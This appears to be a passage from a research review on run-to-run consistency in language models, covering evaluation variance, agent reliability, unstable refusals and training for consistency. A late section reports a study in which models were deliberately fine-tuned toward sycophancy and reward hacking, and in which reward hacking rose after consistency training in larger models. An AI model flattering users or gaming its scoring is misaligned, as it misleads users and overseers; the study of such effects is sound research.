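Averaging a few runs largely fixes this. If the scores follow a bell curve, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 95%, and averaging two runs of each model would raise the 88% to about the same level.

Most of the variation in individual results came from stable differences between tasks, questions and systems. Differences that raised or lowered a whole run's score accounted for only 1.2% of the variance between strategies and 0.6% between models. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained in both cases. This remainder probably includes changes from right to wrong on single questions, which partly cancel out in a total score.

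The causes of the run-to-run spread on ReasonBENCH are less clear. Potamitis and colleagues found that more reasoning effort reduced the spread no more than a lower temperature did, but they didn't test hardware or RLHF. Some of the reasoning strategies also involve random choices, and the grading can vary on one task because another language model marks the answers. A wide spread on ReasonBENCH therefore can't show that a model's fine-tuning made it unstable.

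### Why more runs can't replace more questions

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how much repeated runs improve the estimate of a model's ability. They tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs.

Let N be the number of questions and R the number of runs per question. Let B be the variance of the success rates between questions, and W the average of p(1 − p), the run-to-run variance on a single question. The variance of the average score is then

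(B + W/R) / N

Adding questions shrinks the whole expression, but adding runs shrinks only W/R, so B/N remains even with unlimited runs. Wang calls this remainder data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

For a model that scores 72% on average, B might be 0.15 and W 0.051. The standard error of its score would be:

| Test design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one run each | 100 | 4.5 points |
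| 100 questions, five runs each | 500 | 4.0 points |
| 100 questions, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 500 questions, one run each | 500 | 2.0 points |

In the LeetCode data, even unlimited runs would narrow a confidence interval by at most 23% for the most variable model and 14% for the median one. On about 80% of problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little run-to-run variation to average out.

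Zhou and colleagues found that treating every run as an independent observation made error bars about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for describing performance on the 99 problems tested. With error bars that accounted for the shared problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

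The 23% limit applies to this test at temperature 0.3. A higher temperature, or more questions of middling difficulty, would increase W and make repetition more useful. Some of W may come from the marking, because LeetCode rejected 7.3% of runs for taking too long, and the running time it measures can vary for identical programs.

Researchers studying stability often want to measure W itself, which requires more than one run per question. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs, then using the rest of the budget for new questions. Training that pushes success rates toward 0% or 100%, as GRPO often does, lowers W and raises B. Further runs therefore reduce the error bar less as a model becomes more repeatable.

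### Resampling one model and training it again

A single model's score varies from one evaluation to the next. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B scored between 20.4% and 23.3% on AIME 2025 over six evaluations. Its base model scored between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs on 120 AIME problems.

The 2.9-point range for the trained model is about what sampling should produce. Six draws typically span about 2.5 standard deviations, so this range implies a standard deviation of a little over one point. With the study's usual 16 replies to each of 30 questions, independent sampling could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points at this level of accuracy. A two-point difference between two temperatures on AIME 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that temperature matters.

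Training the model again adds a further source of variation, and more replies from one copy can't reveal how much the copies differ. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with several methods and seeds, then tested each copy with greedy decoding. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) instead retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and sampled up to 256 replies per AIME question:

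| Training method and size | Copies | Measure | Range between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B | 3 | GSM8K accuracy | 57.5%–58.6% |
| DPO, 3B | 2 | GSM8K accuracy | 12.4%–16.5% |
| GRPO, 7B | 3 | AIME pass@1 | 7.6%–8.7% |
| GRPO, 7B | 3 | AIME pass@256 | 43.3%–47.8% |

The standard deviation between copies at 1.5B was 0.57 points for GRPO and 0.61 for DPO. For DPO at 3B, Li reports 2.01 points and suggests that stability may depend on model size. The evidence for this is thin. The 3B figure comes from only two copies and is half the gap between them, whereas the formula used for the 0.57 would give 2.84. In another experiment in the same study, DPO trained with five seeds at 1.5B had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so the 3B model may not be unusual.

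Formatting may also explain part of the 3B gap. Before this fine-tuning, the 3B model scored 10.7% under strict marking, but 62.9% when the software accepted answers in other formats. Two copies of the model could be equally good at mathematics and still get different scores because one follows the expected format more often.

A software error at first hid the variation. Changing the seed in Li's code did not change the order of the training data, so supposedly separate DPO runs at 1.5B produced identical models, all scoring 51.18%. After Li fixed the error, the DPO average was 49.08%. A reported deviation of zero can therefore mean that researchers trained the same model several times.

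Differences in average accuracy were fairly small in other GRPO experiments. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find where to click on a screen, three copies from the same checkpoint differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three tests. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports deviations of about 0.45 points between copies, averaged over six mathematics tests.

Coverage may vary more than average accuracy. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the copy with the lowest pass@1 had the highest pass@256, so retraining with the same recipe might change how concentrated a model's answers are. However, judging from the percentages, the test appears to have had 90 problems, and the largest gap in pass@256 would then be only four problems.

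Many comparisons of stability use just one trained copy per method, so their error bars leave out variation between training runs. This omission matters most when results are close. Yue and colleagues found only a 1.3-point spread among six reinforcement learning algorithms on one measure, which retraining alone could easily produce. By contrast, Olmo 3 lost about two-thirds of its semantic variety, far more than any seed effect in these experiments, and a related loss appeared in OLMo-2. Qin and colleagues found steadier success rates after GRPO, and this result also appeared in several model sizes and another model family, so a lucky seed probably doesn't explain it.

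### A comparison that would isolate the effect

A fair test of PPO, DPO and GRPO would start all three from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts. PPO and GRPO generate new responses during training, so the three methods could not train on exactly the same responses, but researchers could sample DPO's pairs from the starting checkpoint and label them with the reward model used for PPO and GRPO. They would also need a control model, given further SFT on the preferred responses, to measure how much of any change comes from training longer on those responses.

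The number of copies researchers need to train depends on how much the copies' scores vary. To detect a two-point difference between two methods 80% of the time, they would need only a few copies of each if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.6 points, but about 20 of each if it is 2.3. A small pilot could show which figure is closer. Researchers should also check that different seeds produce different weights.

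Each copy should then answer the same questions at a range of decoding settings, including the temperature used in training. Temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 1.3, with and without top-p, would cover most of the range where earlier studies found changes. For the greedy runs, the researchers could use FP32 or a server mode that always adds numbers in the same order. LMSYS tested such a mode on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per test. Normal processing produced up to 18 different outputs for the same input, while the fixed-order mode always produced one but was about 34% slower on average.

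Several hundred questions with at least 32 replies each would give reasonable estimates of both accuracy and answer entropy. Small samples make entropy look lower than it is, because rare answers often don't appear. With ten equally likely answers and 16 replies, the estimate is about 0.3 nats too low. The error is larger for the model with more varied answers, so a small sample can hide part of the variety lost in training.

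Run-to-run variance depends on how often a model is right, so researchers also need to compare PPO, DPO, GRPO and SFT at equal accuracy. They could save checkpoints throughout training and compare those with the same average accuracy.

Two models with the same average success rate can still differ on individual questions, so researchers should also compare them on questions where their success rates are similar. They should choose these questions using half of the replies and measure stability on the other half. Otherwise, a question might qualify only because of a lucky set of replies, and its success rate would appear to change when the model returned to its usual performance.

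The full design requires 32 replies for every combination of four training methods, five seeds, 500 questions and ten decoding settings. That is 3.2 million replies, plus those from the starting checkpoint. Testing fewer settings on most of the questions would reduce that number. Li's study already has shared starting checkpoints, common code and several seeds. But it used greedy decoding to test the copies, so it measures how much accuracy differs between copies, not how much repeated samples from each copy vary.

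## What does this mean for reliability?

Repeatable answers are useful only when they are correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, running it again won't reveal the mistake. Training that makes outputs more alike can therefore make a model more dependable on tasks it can do, but also make its errors harder to detect on tasks it can't.

### Two agents with the same success rate

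An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as looking up a customer's records and changing a booking. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance on every task, independently each time, so it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The second always completes 90% of the tasks and never completes the rest, so its pass^8 is still 90%. Most real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, like the one in the middle row:

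| Success rate on each task | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 90% | 70% | 58% | 51% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Pass^k therefore has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the overall average to the eighth power would give 43% for all three agents. *WRIT* (2026) gives the usual estimate for one task as the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in eight runs, 35 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is 50%. Pass^8 is zero for that task because the only possible set of eight includes the failed run.

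The agent in the last row is better for unattended work if someone knows which tasks it fails. Rabanser and colleagues point out that developers can debug a fixed set of failures or put guardrails around it, which they can't do if different tasks fail on each run. The agent in the first row is better if someone checks every result and can try again, since a second attempt raises its chance of success to 99% but never helps the agent in the last row.

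### How consistent are current agents?

In Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 18 models each made 20 attempts at 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Software checked the final records for missing, wrong or unwanted changes. Four of the models show how much consistency varies:

| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
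|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are within a point of each other on average, but GPT-6 Astra dependably completes more than twice as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but rarely succeeded on every attempt at a task. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records, so a business might not notice the failure.

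*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in accounting work. Eleven models attempted each of 45 tasks eight times, completing an auditor's spreadsheet from supporting documents. An attempt passed only if it met every applicable check, about ten per task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of attempts but only 44% of tasks all eight times. If it had a 69% chance of passing every task, it would have passed about 5% of them all eight times, so much of its success came from tasks it could do dependably. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed 16% of tasks all eight times and Kimi K3 passed none.

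Frontier models look much more consistent on *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of dependent software calls. Each model attempted 467 tasks five times. The share of tasks that frontier models solved every time was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate. The gap was 14.6 points for gpt-5-mini and 26.3 points for gpt-5.4-mini, both smaller models. All 19 models solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share they solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. Strong and weak models on this benchmark therefore differ mostly in how reliably they repeat a success.

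An agent with a small gap can still fail often, because its failures can repeat too. On *SWE Atlas*, many models failed roughly half of the coding tasks on all three attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, groups its tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. GPT-6 Astra got each "stop" task either right on all three attempts or wrong on all three. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent managed 11%.

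#### Has consistency kept up with accuracy?

The longest comparison suggests that models haven't become more consistent from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily on both. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well models predict their own success, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, and the newest models weren't reliably better on both benchmarks.

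Part of this lag arises because the consistency measure scores repeated failure as highly as repeated success. An agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% on every task would show no gain in consistency, although its pass^8 would rise from almost zero to 43%. This may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task, but some small models may just fail more consistently. They do note that low accuracy probably explains why some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks.

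Li and colleagues also used their business tasks to train agents with reinforcement learning, which made the agents competitive with frontier models. But the success rates above come from finished models, so they don't show how PPO, DPO or GRPO affected consistency. GRPO's tendency to push success rates towards 0% or 100% may be one reason frontier models lose so little on *APIFlow-Bench*, but testing this would require versions of the models from before that training.

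### When agreement stops being evidence

A common way to estimate whether a model knows an answer is to ask the question several times and see whether the replies agree. This works when correct answers repeat and wrong ones vary. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, and its most common answer is right on 60 of them. If all ten answers agree on 30 of those 60 questions and on one of the other 40, unanimous answers are right 30 times out of 31, or 97% of the time.

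Suppose training makes the model more uniform without changing which answers are most common. The samples now agree on 54 of the 60 questions where the most common answer is right and 24 of the 40 where it is wrong, so unanimous answers are right in 54 of 78 cases, or 69%. If the samples agreed on every question, unanimous answers would be right 60% of the time, which is the model's overall accuracy, and unanimity would no longer help identify correct answers. Majority votes have the same problem when most replies share an error.

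Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often a model's samples all agree. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B answered each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ten times at temperature 1. All ten replies fell into one group on 40% of the questions, or on 79% with a different grouping method.

When all ten replies to a question are in one group, uncertainty measures based on differences between samples are zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The measures therefore can't rank these questions, and their AUROC was exactly 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measures weren't much use on the other questions either, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.572.

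#### What counts as the same answer?

The 40% and 79% figures both depend on rough tests of whether replies mean the same thing. For the 40% figure, Liu treated two replies as the same if they shared at least 40% of their distinct pairs of adjacent characters, or if both were that similar to a third reply. The 79% figure comes from comparing embeddings, with a similarity cutoff of 0.85. Raising that cutoff to 0.90 increased the figure to 92%, and lowering it to 0.80 reduced it to 60%. This is odd because a stricter cutoff should produce more groups, not fewer.

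A stricter test groups two replies together only if each logically implies the other. On a subset of 200 questions, three models trained to judge this put all ten replies in one group for 6% to 9% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the character method. Liu argues that this test is too strict because it separates replies that give the same answer with different supporting details. That is reasonable, but the share of questions with a single answer could then be under a tenth or over three-quarters, depending on the definition.

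The replies were also limited to 40 tokens. In a test of 50 questions, raising the limit to 100 tokens cut the share of questions whose replies all fell into one group from 32% to 10%, and raising it to 200 cut it to 8%. Liu attributes part of this fall to the character measure, which tends to give longer texts lower similarity scores. The paper also compares 33.5% at 200 tokens with 0% for a base model, but it used embeddings of Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies for the first figure and the character method for the second. By the character method, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 1.0% in the main comparison of models.

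#### How much comes from DPO?

Liu tested two series of models on 200 of the questions to find out which training stage was responsible. Zephyr starts from Mistral-7B and goes through SFT and then DPO. Tülu 3 starts from Llama-3.1-8B, and its final stage here combines DPO with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

| | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: questions with one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
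| Zephyr: average groups in ten replies | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Zephyr: token entropy (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
| Tülu 3: questions with one group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3: average groups in ten replies | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse, but the evidence is weak. In Zephyr, DPO raised the number of questions with one group from three to eight out of 200, which could be due to chance. The average number of groups fell about as much during SFT as during DPO. In Tülu 3, the average fell during SFT and then partly recovered.

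DPO also added only 2.5 percentage points in Zephyr, a sixteenth of the headline 40% reported for Qwen3-14B. On the same 200 questions, Qwen3-14B rose from 1.0% for the base model to 28.5% for the finished one, so its training as a whole clearly made its short replies more alike. But no version from after SFT alone is public, so nobody can tell how much each stage contributed. Qwen3's developers made the finished 4B and 8B models by distillation, and if they did the same for the 14B model, DPO may have had little to do with the increase.

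#### What token entropy can still reveal

Token entropy is calculated from the probabilities behind a single reply, so it can vary between questions even when ten samples all agree. If an alternative answer has a 5% probability, there is a 60% chance that it never appears in ten samples, but it still adds to the entropy at the point where the answers diverge. In Zephyr, token entropy after DPO was still 66% of the base model's.

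On Qwen3-14B's questions with one group, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, meaning it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time. This is better than chance but too weak to rely on alone. Over all 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.599, and a lower-compute sampling method that compares five replies with the original scored 0.588, which was not a statistically significant difference. These scores are also less certain because a small 3B model labelled which answers were correct. Asking Qwen3-14B whether its own answers were true did worse than chance, at 0.427.

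Token entropy was more informative in mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, its AUROC reached 0.724, and keeping only the lowest-entropy half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Reply length was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.849, because wrong solutions tended to be longer. Entropy added almost no information once length was known.

### Refusals that change between runs

Safety tests often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, checked how repeatable such results are for four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two public test sets with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model then labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Over the 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of requests received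 more than one label, depending on the model. The next table gives the share whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of the 81 changes in that cell. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 identical sets, so most of that model's rise from 5.1% to 23.6% is probably real.

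Many changes were also between refusing and partially helping. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text, where the boundary of harm is unclear, were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable.

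Testing a model at one setting can give a good estimate of its average refusal rate at that setting, because chance differences on individual requests partly cancel out. If a model answered 876 requests once each and never complied, its average compliance rate on similar requests would probably be below about 0.3%. This result would be much weaker evidence about any one request, since a model that complied with a particular request a quarter of the time would still refuse it 75% of the time. Even after five refusals in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the compliance rate for that request would be about 45%.

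Individual results are also less dependable at higher temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single label matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly inflated because the single run is one of the five. A developer who tests at temperature 0 and releases the model at temperature 1 therefore hasn't measured how it will behave for users.

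The experiment doesn't show how training affects the stability of refusals. All four models were already instruction-tuned, and Larsen didn't compare any of them before and after DPO or another training stage.

### One student, two screening results

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, tested repeatability on a task closer to practical use. They asked commercial models to predict whether students would score above the screening threshold on a depression questionnaire, given their age, sex and scores on other psychological questionnaires. The test used existing data and did not affect any student's care. A student counted as flagged if the model gave a probability of at least 0.5.

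GPT-5.4 mini with two worked examples in the prompt and Gemini 3 Flash with four reached the final test of 2,258 students. Both were about 77% accurate. When the researchers called each model ten times per student at temperature 0.1, GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent for 23.6% of the students and Gemini 3 Flash for 1.5%. They counted a model as inconsistent for a student if the ten calls didn't all give the same decision or if any reply was unusable.

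Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 didn't clearly make results more consistent. In a sample of 400 students with five calls each, GPT-5.4 mini gave inconsistent results for 15.5% of students at temperature 0 and 16.5% at 0.1. How close a student's median probability was to the cutoff mattered more. All 47 students within 0.05 of the cutoff got inconsistent results, compared with 51 of the 1,497 who were at least 0.2 away. Gemini 3 Flash gave no student a median probability within 0.05 of the cutoff, which may partly explain why its decisions were steadier.

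The study doesn't identify the cause of the difference, because the models, the prompts and the companies' servers all differed, and it didn't compare either model before and after a training stage. The two-example prompt doesn't always produce unstable results, since Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs with it had no inconsistencies in a smaller test of 120 students.

Having a person review every student within 0.2 of the cutoff would cover 90% of GPT-5.4 mini's inconsistent cases, but the person would have to review a third of all students. Taking the majority decision from ten calls raised the model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, only from 0.730 to 0.734, which could be chance.

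Gemini 3 Flash's consistency didn't make it more accurate. It was wrong about roughly 500 students, including 175 of the 631 who had scored above the threshold, but inconsistent about only 34. It would therefore have repeated most of its mistakes on all ten calls, and a reviewer who looked only for disagreement between calls would have missed them.

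## Can a model be trained to be stable?

Researchers can train a model to give consistent answers, but a reward for consistency is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Rewarding correct answers across a set of related questions avoids this problem, although it has worked little better than rewarding each question separately. Other methods instead try to keep several good answers likely, which usually lowers quality somewhat.

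### Scoring responses as a group

A consistency reward depends on the model's other responses as well as the one being scored, unlike an ordinary reward, which scores each response separately. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a consistency reward for systems that look up documents before answering. The model answers several paraphrases of a question, and the reward for each response is its average similarity to the responses to the other paraphrases.

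Suppose a shop's chatbot answers four paraphrases of a question about returns. Three responses give a limit of 30 days and one gives 60. If similarity is 1 for the same limit and 0 otherwise, each "30 days" response gets a reward of 2/3, because it matches two of the other three, and the "60 days" response gets 0. The group's average is 0.5, so GRPO makes "30 days" more likely and "60 days" less likely, whatever the shop's actual policy is.

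The published method measures similarity by counting shared word sequences, so it also penalizes harmless differences in wording. Where the correct answer is known, developers can add a reward for accuracy. On six question-answering benchmarks, the method made answers more consistent across paraphrased questions while keeping or improving accuracy. All tests used deterministic decoding, so they measured robustness to rewording rather than sampling variance.

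### Advice for men and women

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, also targeted differences in output between prompts. They used real questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. In one example, a person asks where to study for a master's degree in AI and adds either "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". The two versions formed a group, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta, generated six responses per group during training.

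The reward combined a helpfulness score and a stability score. The helpfulness score measured the entropy of the token frequencies in a response, so responses with more varied vocabulary scored higher. The stability score was highest when the responses to the male and female versions of a prompt had the same entropy.

Neither score depends on what the advice is. "Buy index funds" and "sell your house" each contain three different words, so both have an entropy of 1.58 bits and would get a perfect stability score as a pair. The main results compare average entropy before and after training:

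| | Male version | Female version | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, before | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs, after | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investment, before | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investment, after | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Both gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training, so the change could be partly due to chance. Of the 51 questions tested individually, three had a significant gap before training and two after, and chance alone would produce two or three.

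The only baseline was the untrained version of the same model. Without a comparison to SFT, or to GRPO with the helpfulness score alone, the experiment can't show that the stability score caused the change.

GRPO only compares each reward with the group's average, so any pressure for outputs to agree comes from the reward itself, which PPO could use too. This weakens Prabhune and colleagues' argument that GRPO suits this task because it minimizes variance within a group. The experiment also provides little evidence about resampling, because a model could match the average entropy of the two versions and still give different advice on every run.

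### Correct answers across related questions

Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *CC-LEARN*, rewarded a model for correct answers across a group of similar questions instead of for agreement between its answers. They took a question, such as whether two films are both documentaries involving Iraq, replaced the specifics with placeholders, and generated five variants about other films and countries. The model wrote one short program for all six questions, so the same reasoning had to work for each. The program queried a second model for simple facts.

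The main version of the GRPO reward gave 0.2 points per correct answer, but only if at least four of the six were correct. Three correct answers therefore earned nothing for accuracy, while four earned 0.8. A second version gave 0.2 points for each correct answer regardless of the others. Both also rewarded programs for breaking a question into simple lookups. Averaged over the five test sets, the share of groups that each model got mostly right was:

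| Training | At least 4 of 6 correct | At least 5 of 6 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| SFT on 500 example programs | 28.8% | 19.5% |
| GRPO on the original questions only | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO, credit for each question | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| GRPO, credit only for 4 or more | 33.7% | 23.5% |

Requiring four correct answers improved on per-question credit by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. The margins of error on individual test sets were about two to four points, so neither difference is a clear gain. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general.

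A better source of facts mattered more on some tests. When Ye and colleagues replaced the 7B lookup model with a 32B one, the share of StrategyQA groups with at least four correct answers rose from 16.0% to 34.8%. Many of the inconsistent results there probably came from wrong facts, which consistent reasoning can't fix.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) does this for models that judge two options in both orders. Each response gets 1 for a correct choice or −1 for a wrong one, plus λ if the choices in the two orders match or minus λ if they don't. Ignoring small terms for length and format, a correct response gets 1 − λ if the response in the other order is wrong, while a wrong response gets −1 + λ if the other is also wrong. The correct response therefore scores higher only if λ is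 below 1.

### When agreement reinforces a mistake

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards responses that match the most common answer in their group, rather than a known correct answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes this reward and a simpler one, which equals the chance that another sample gives the same answer. That chance is the answer's current probability, so the most common answer gets the largest reward.

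To see the effect, apply the formula for the ideal KL-penalized model with β = 0.2, and use each new model as the reference model for the next round:

| | Wrong answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer C | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.56 bits |
| Round 1 | 51% | 34% | 15% | 1.44 bits |
| Round 2 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 0.98 bits |
| Round 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.17 bits |

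The model becomes much more consistent but almost stops giving the correct answer. If the correct answer had started at 40% instead, the same process would have raised it to 98%. In their simplified setting, Hwang and Hwang prove that when the pressure to keep answers varied is too weak, training almost always settles on the answer that was most common at the start. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result for majority-vote rewards.

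Training a model towards its own most common answer can still raise accuracy. Suppose single replies are right 45% of the time, but the most common answer is right on 60% of questions. This training could then raise single-reply accuracy to about 60%, but no further unless learning also changed which answers were most common. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that such training can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement between replies rose much faster with a reward based on voting than with one based on known answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

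Reasoning before answering may make it more common for most of a model's runs to agree on the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off without changing the models' weights. In all ten comparisons, two independently sampled wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

A bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse if it is large enough. For groups of 16 samples with one leading answer, Hwang and Hwang calculate that the bonus needs a weight above 1/ln(15), or about 0.37. The weight must be two to three times as large if the software adds the bonus after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In their test of a bonus with a 1.5B model on MATH-500, pass@32 rose but pass@1 fell. The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples, but it can't correct a wrong majority because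 it rewards rare answers whether they are right or wrong.

### Consistency training on flawed models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training a model for consistency also strengthens its existing flaws. They first fine-tuned open models to have a particular flaw, such as sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem) or reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored).

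Each flawed model then responded to new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on responses chosen or produced by one of five consistency methods. One method sampled three responses and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Another asked the model to improve its own draft. All five methods used SFT, so the results don't directly measure the effects of PPO, DPO or GRPO.

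For Llama-3.1-8B, the average changes in how often each flaw appeared were:

| Flaw | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 points | −0.2 points |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in reviews | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Broad harmful behavior learned from risky financial advice | −2.6 | −0.3 |

Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects against the rise in sycophancy. But Meta's Instruct model also went through SFT, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF. Starting rates could also matter, because sycophancy began at an average of 77.6% across the models in the study, and a model that starts near 100% can't become much more sycophantic.

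Consistency training may strengthen habits that stay the same from sample to sample and weaken erratic ones. The sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of confirmation and praise, while the attempts at reward hacking varied widely.

A control experiment supports only part of this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned flawed models on a single greedy response per prompt, without selecting or revising responses. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points on average, compared with 9.1 for the five consistency methods. Training on the model's own responses could therefore account for most of the 9.1-point drop. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points in the control but rose by 4.2 with the consistency methods, so selecting or revising responses may have caused the rise. However, only one of the five methods increased sycophancy significantly relative to the control.

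The direction of the effect can also change with model size. In two 70B models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Each combination of model and method had only one run, but the result is a reason for developers to repeat safety tests after consistency training, on models of the size they plan to release.

Two other methods trained models to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as they would without the cue. They cut reward hacking by 55 and 49 points, but the models' average MMLU scores were 28% and 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. Some of the drop in reward hacking may therefore come from damage to the models' general abilities.

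### Keeping several good answers

For tasks with many good answers, researchers have tried to make the outputs of preference-trained models less repetitive. Soft Preference Learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, gives a separate weight, α, to the part of the KL penalty that rewards variety. The weight β then controls only the pull towards the reference model.

If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model writes them equally often, the ideal model at β = 0.1 writes A this often:

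| α | A's share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 98% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |

At α = 1, the model reproduces the split in people's preferences. But increasing α weakens the reference model's influence, because the formula raises that model's odds to the power β/α. If the reference model writes a fluent sentence 1,000 times as often as a garbled one, that advantage shrinks to a factor of two at α = 1. Keeping garbled text out then depends mostly on the learned preferences.

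In tests with Mistral-7B models, quality fell at high α, but less steeply than when Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of an ordinary DPO model. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On hard GSM8K problems, the more varied model did 10% better with 128 attempts and needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

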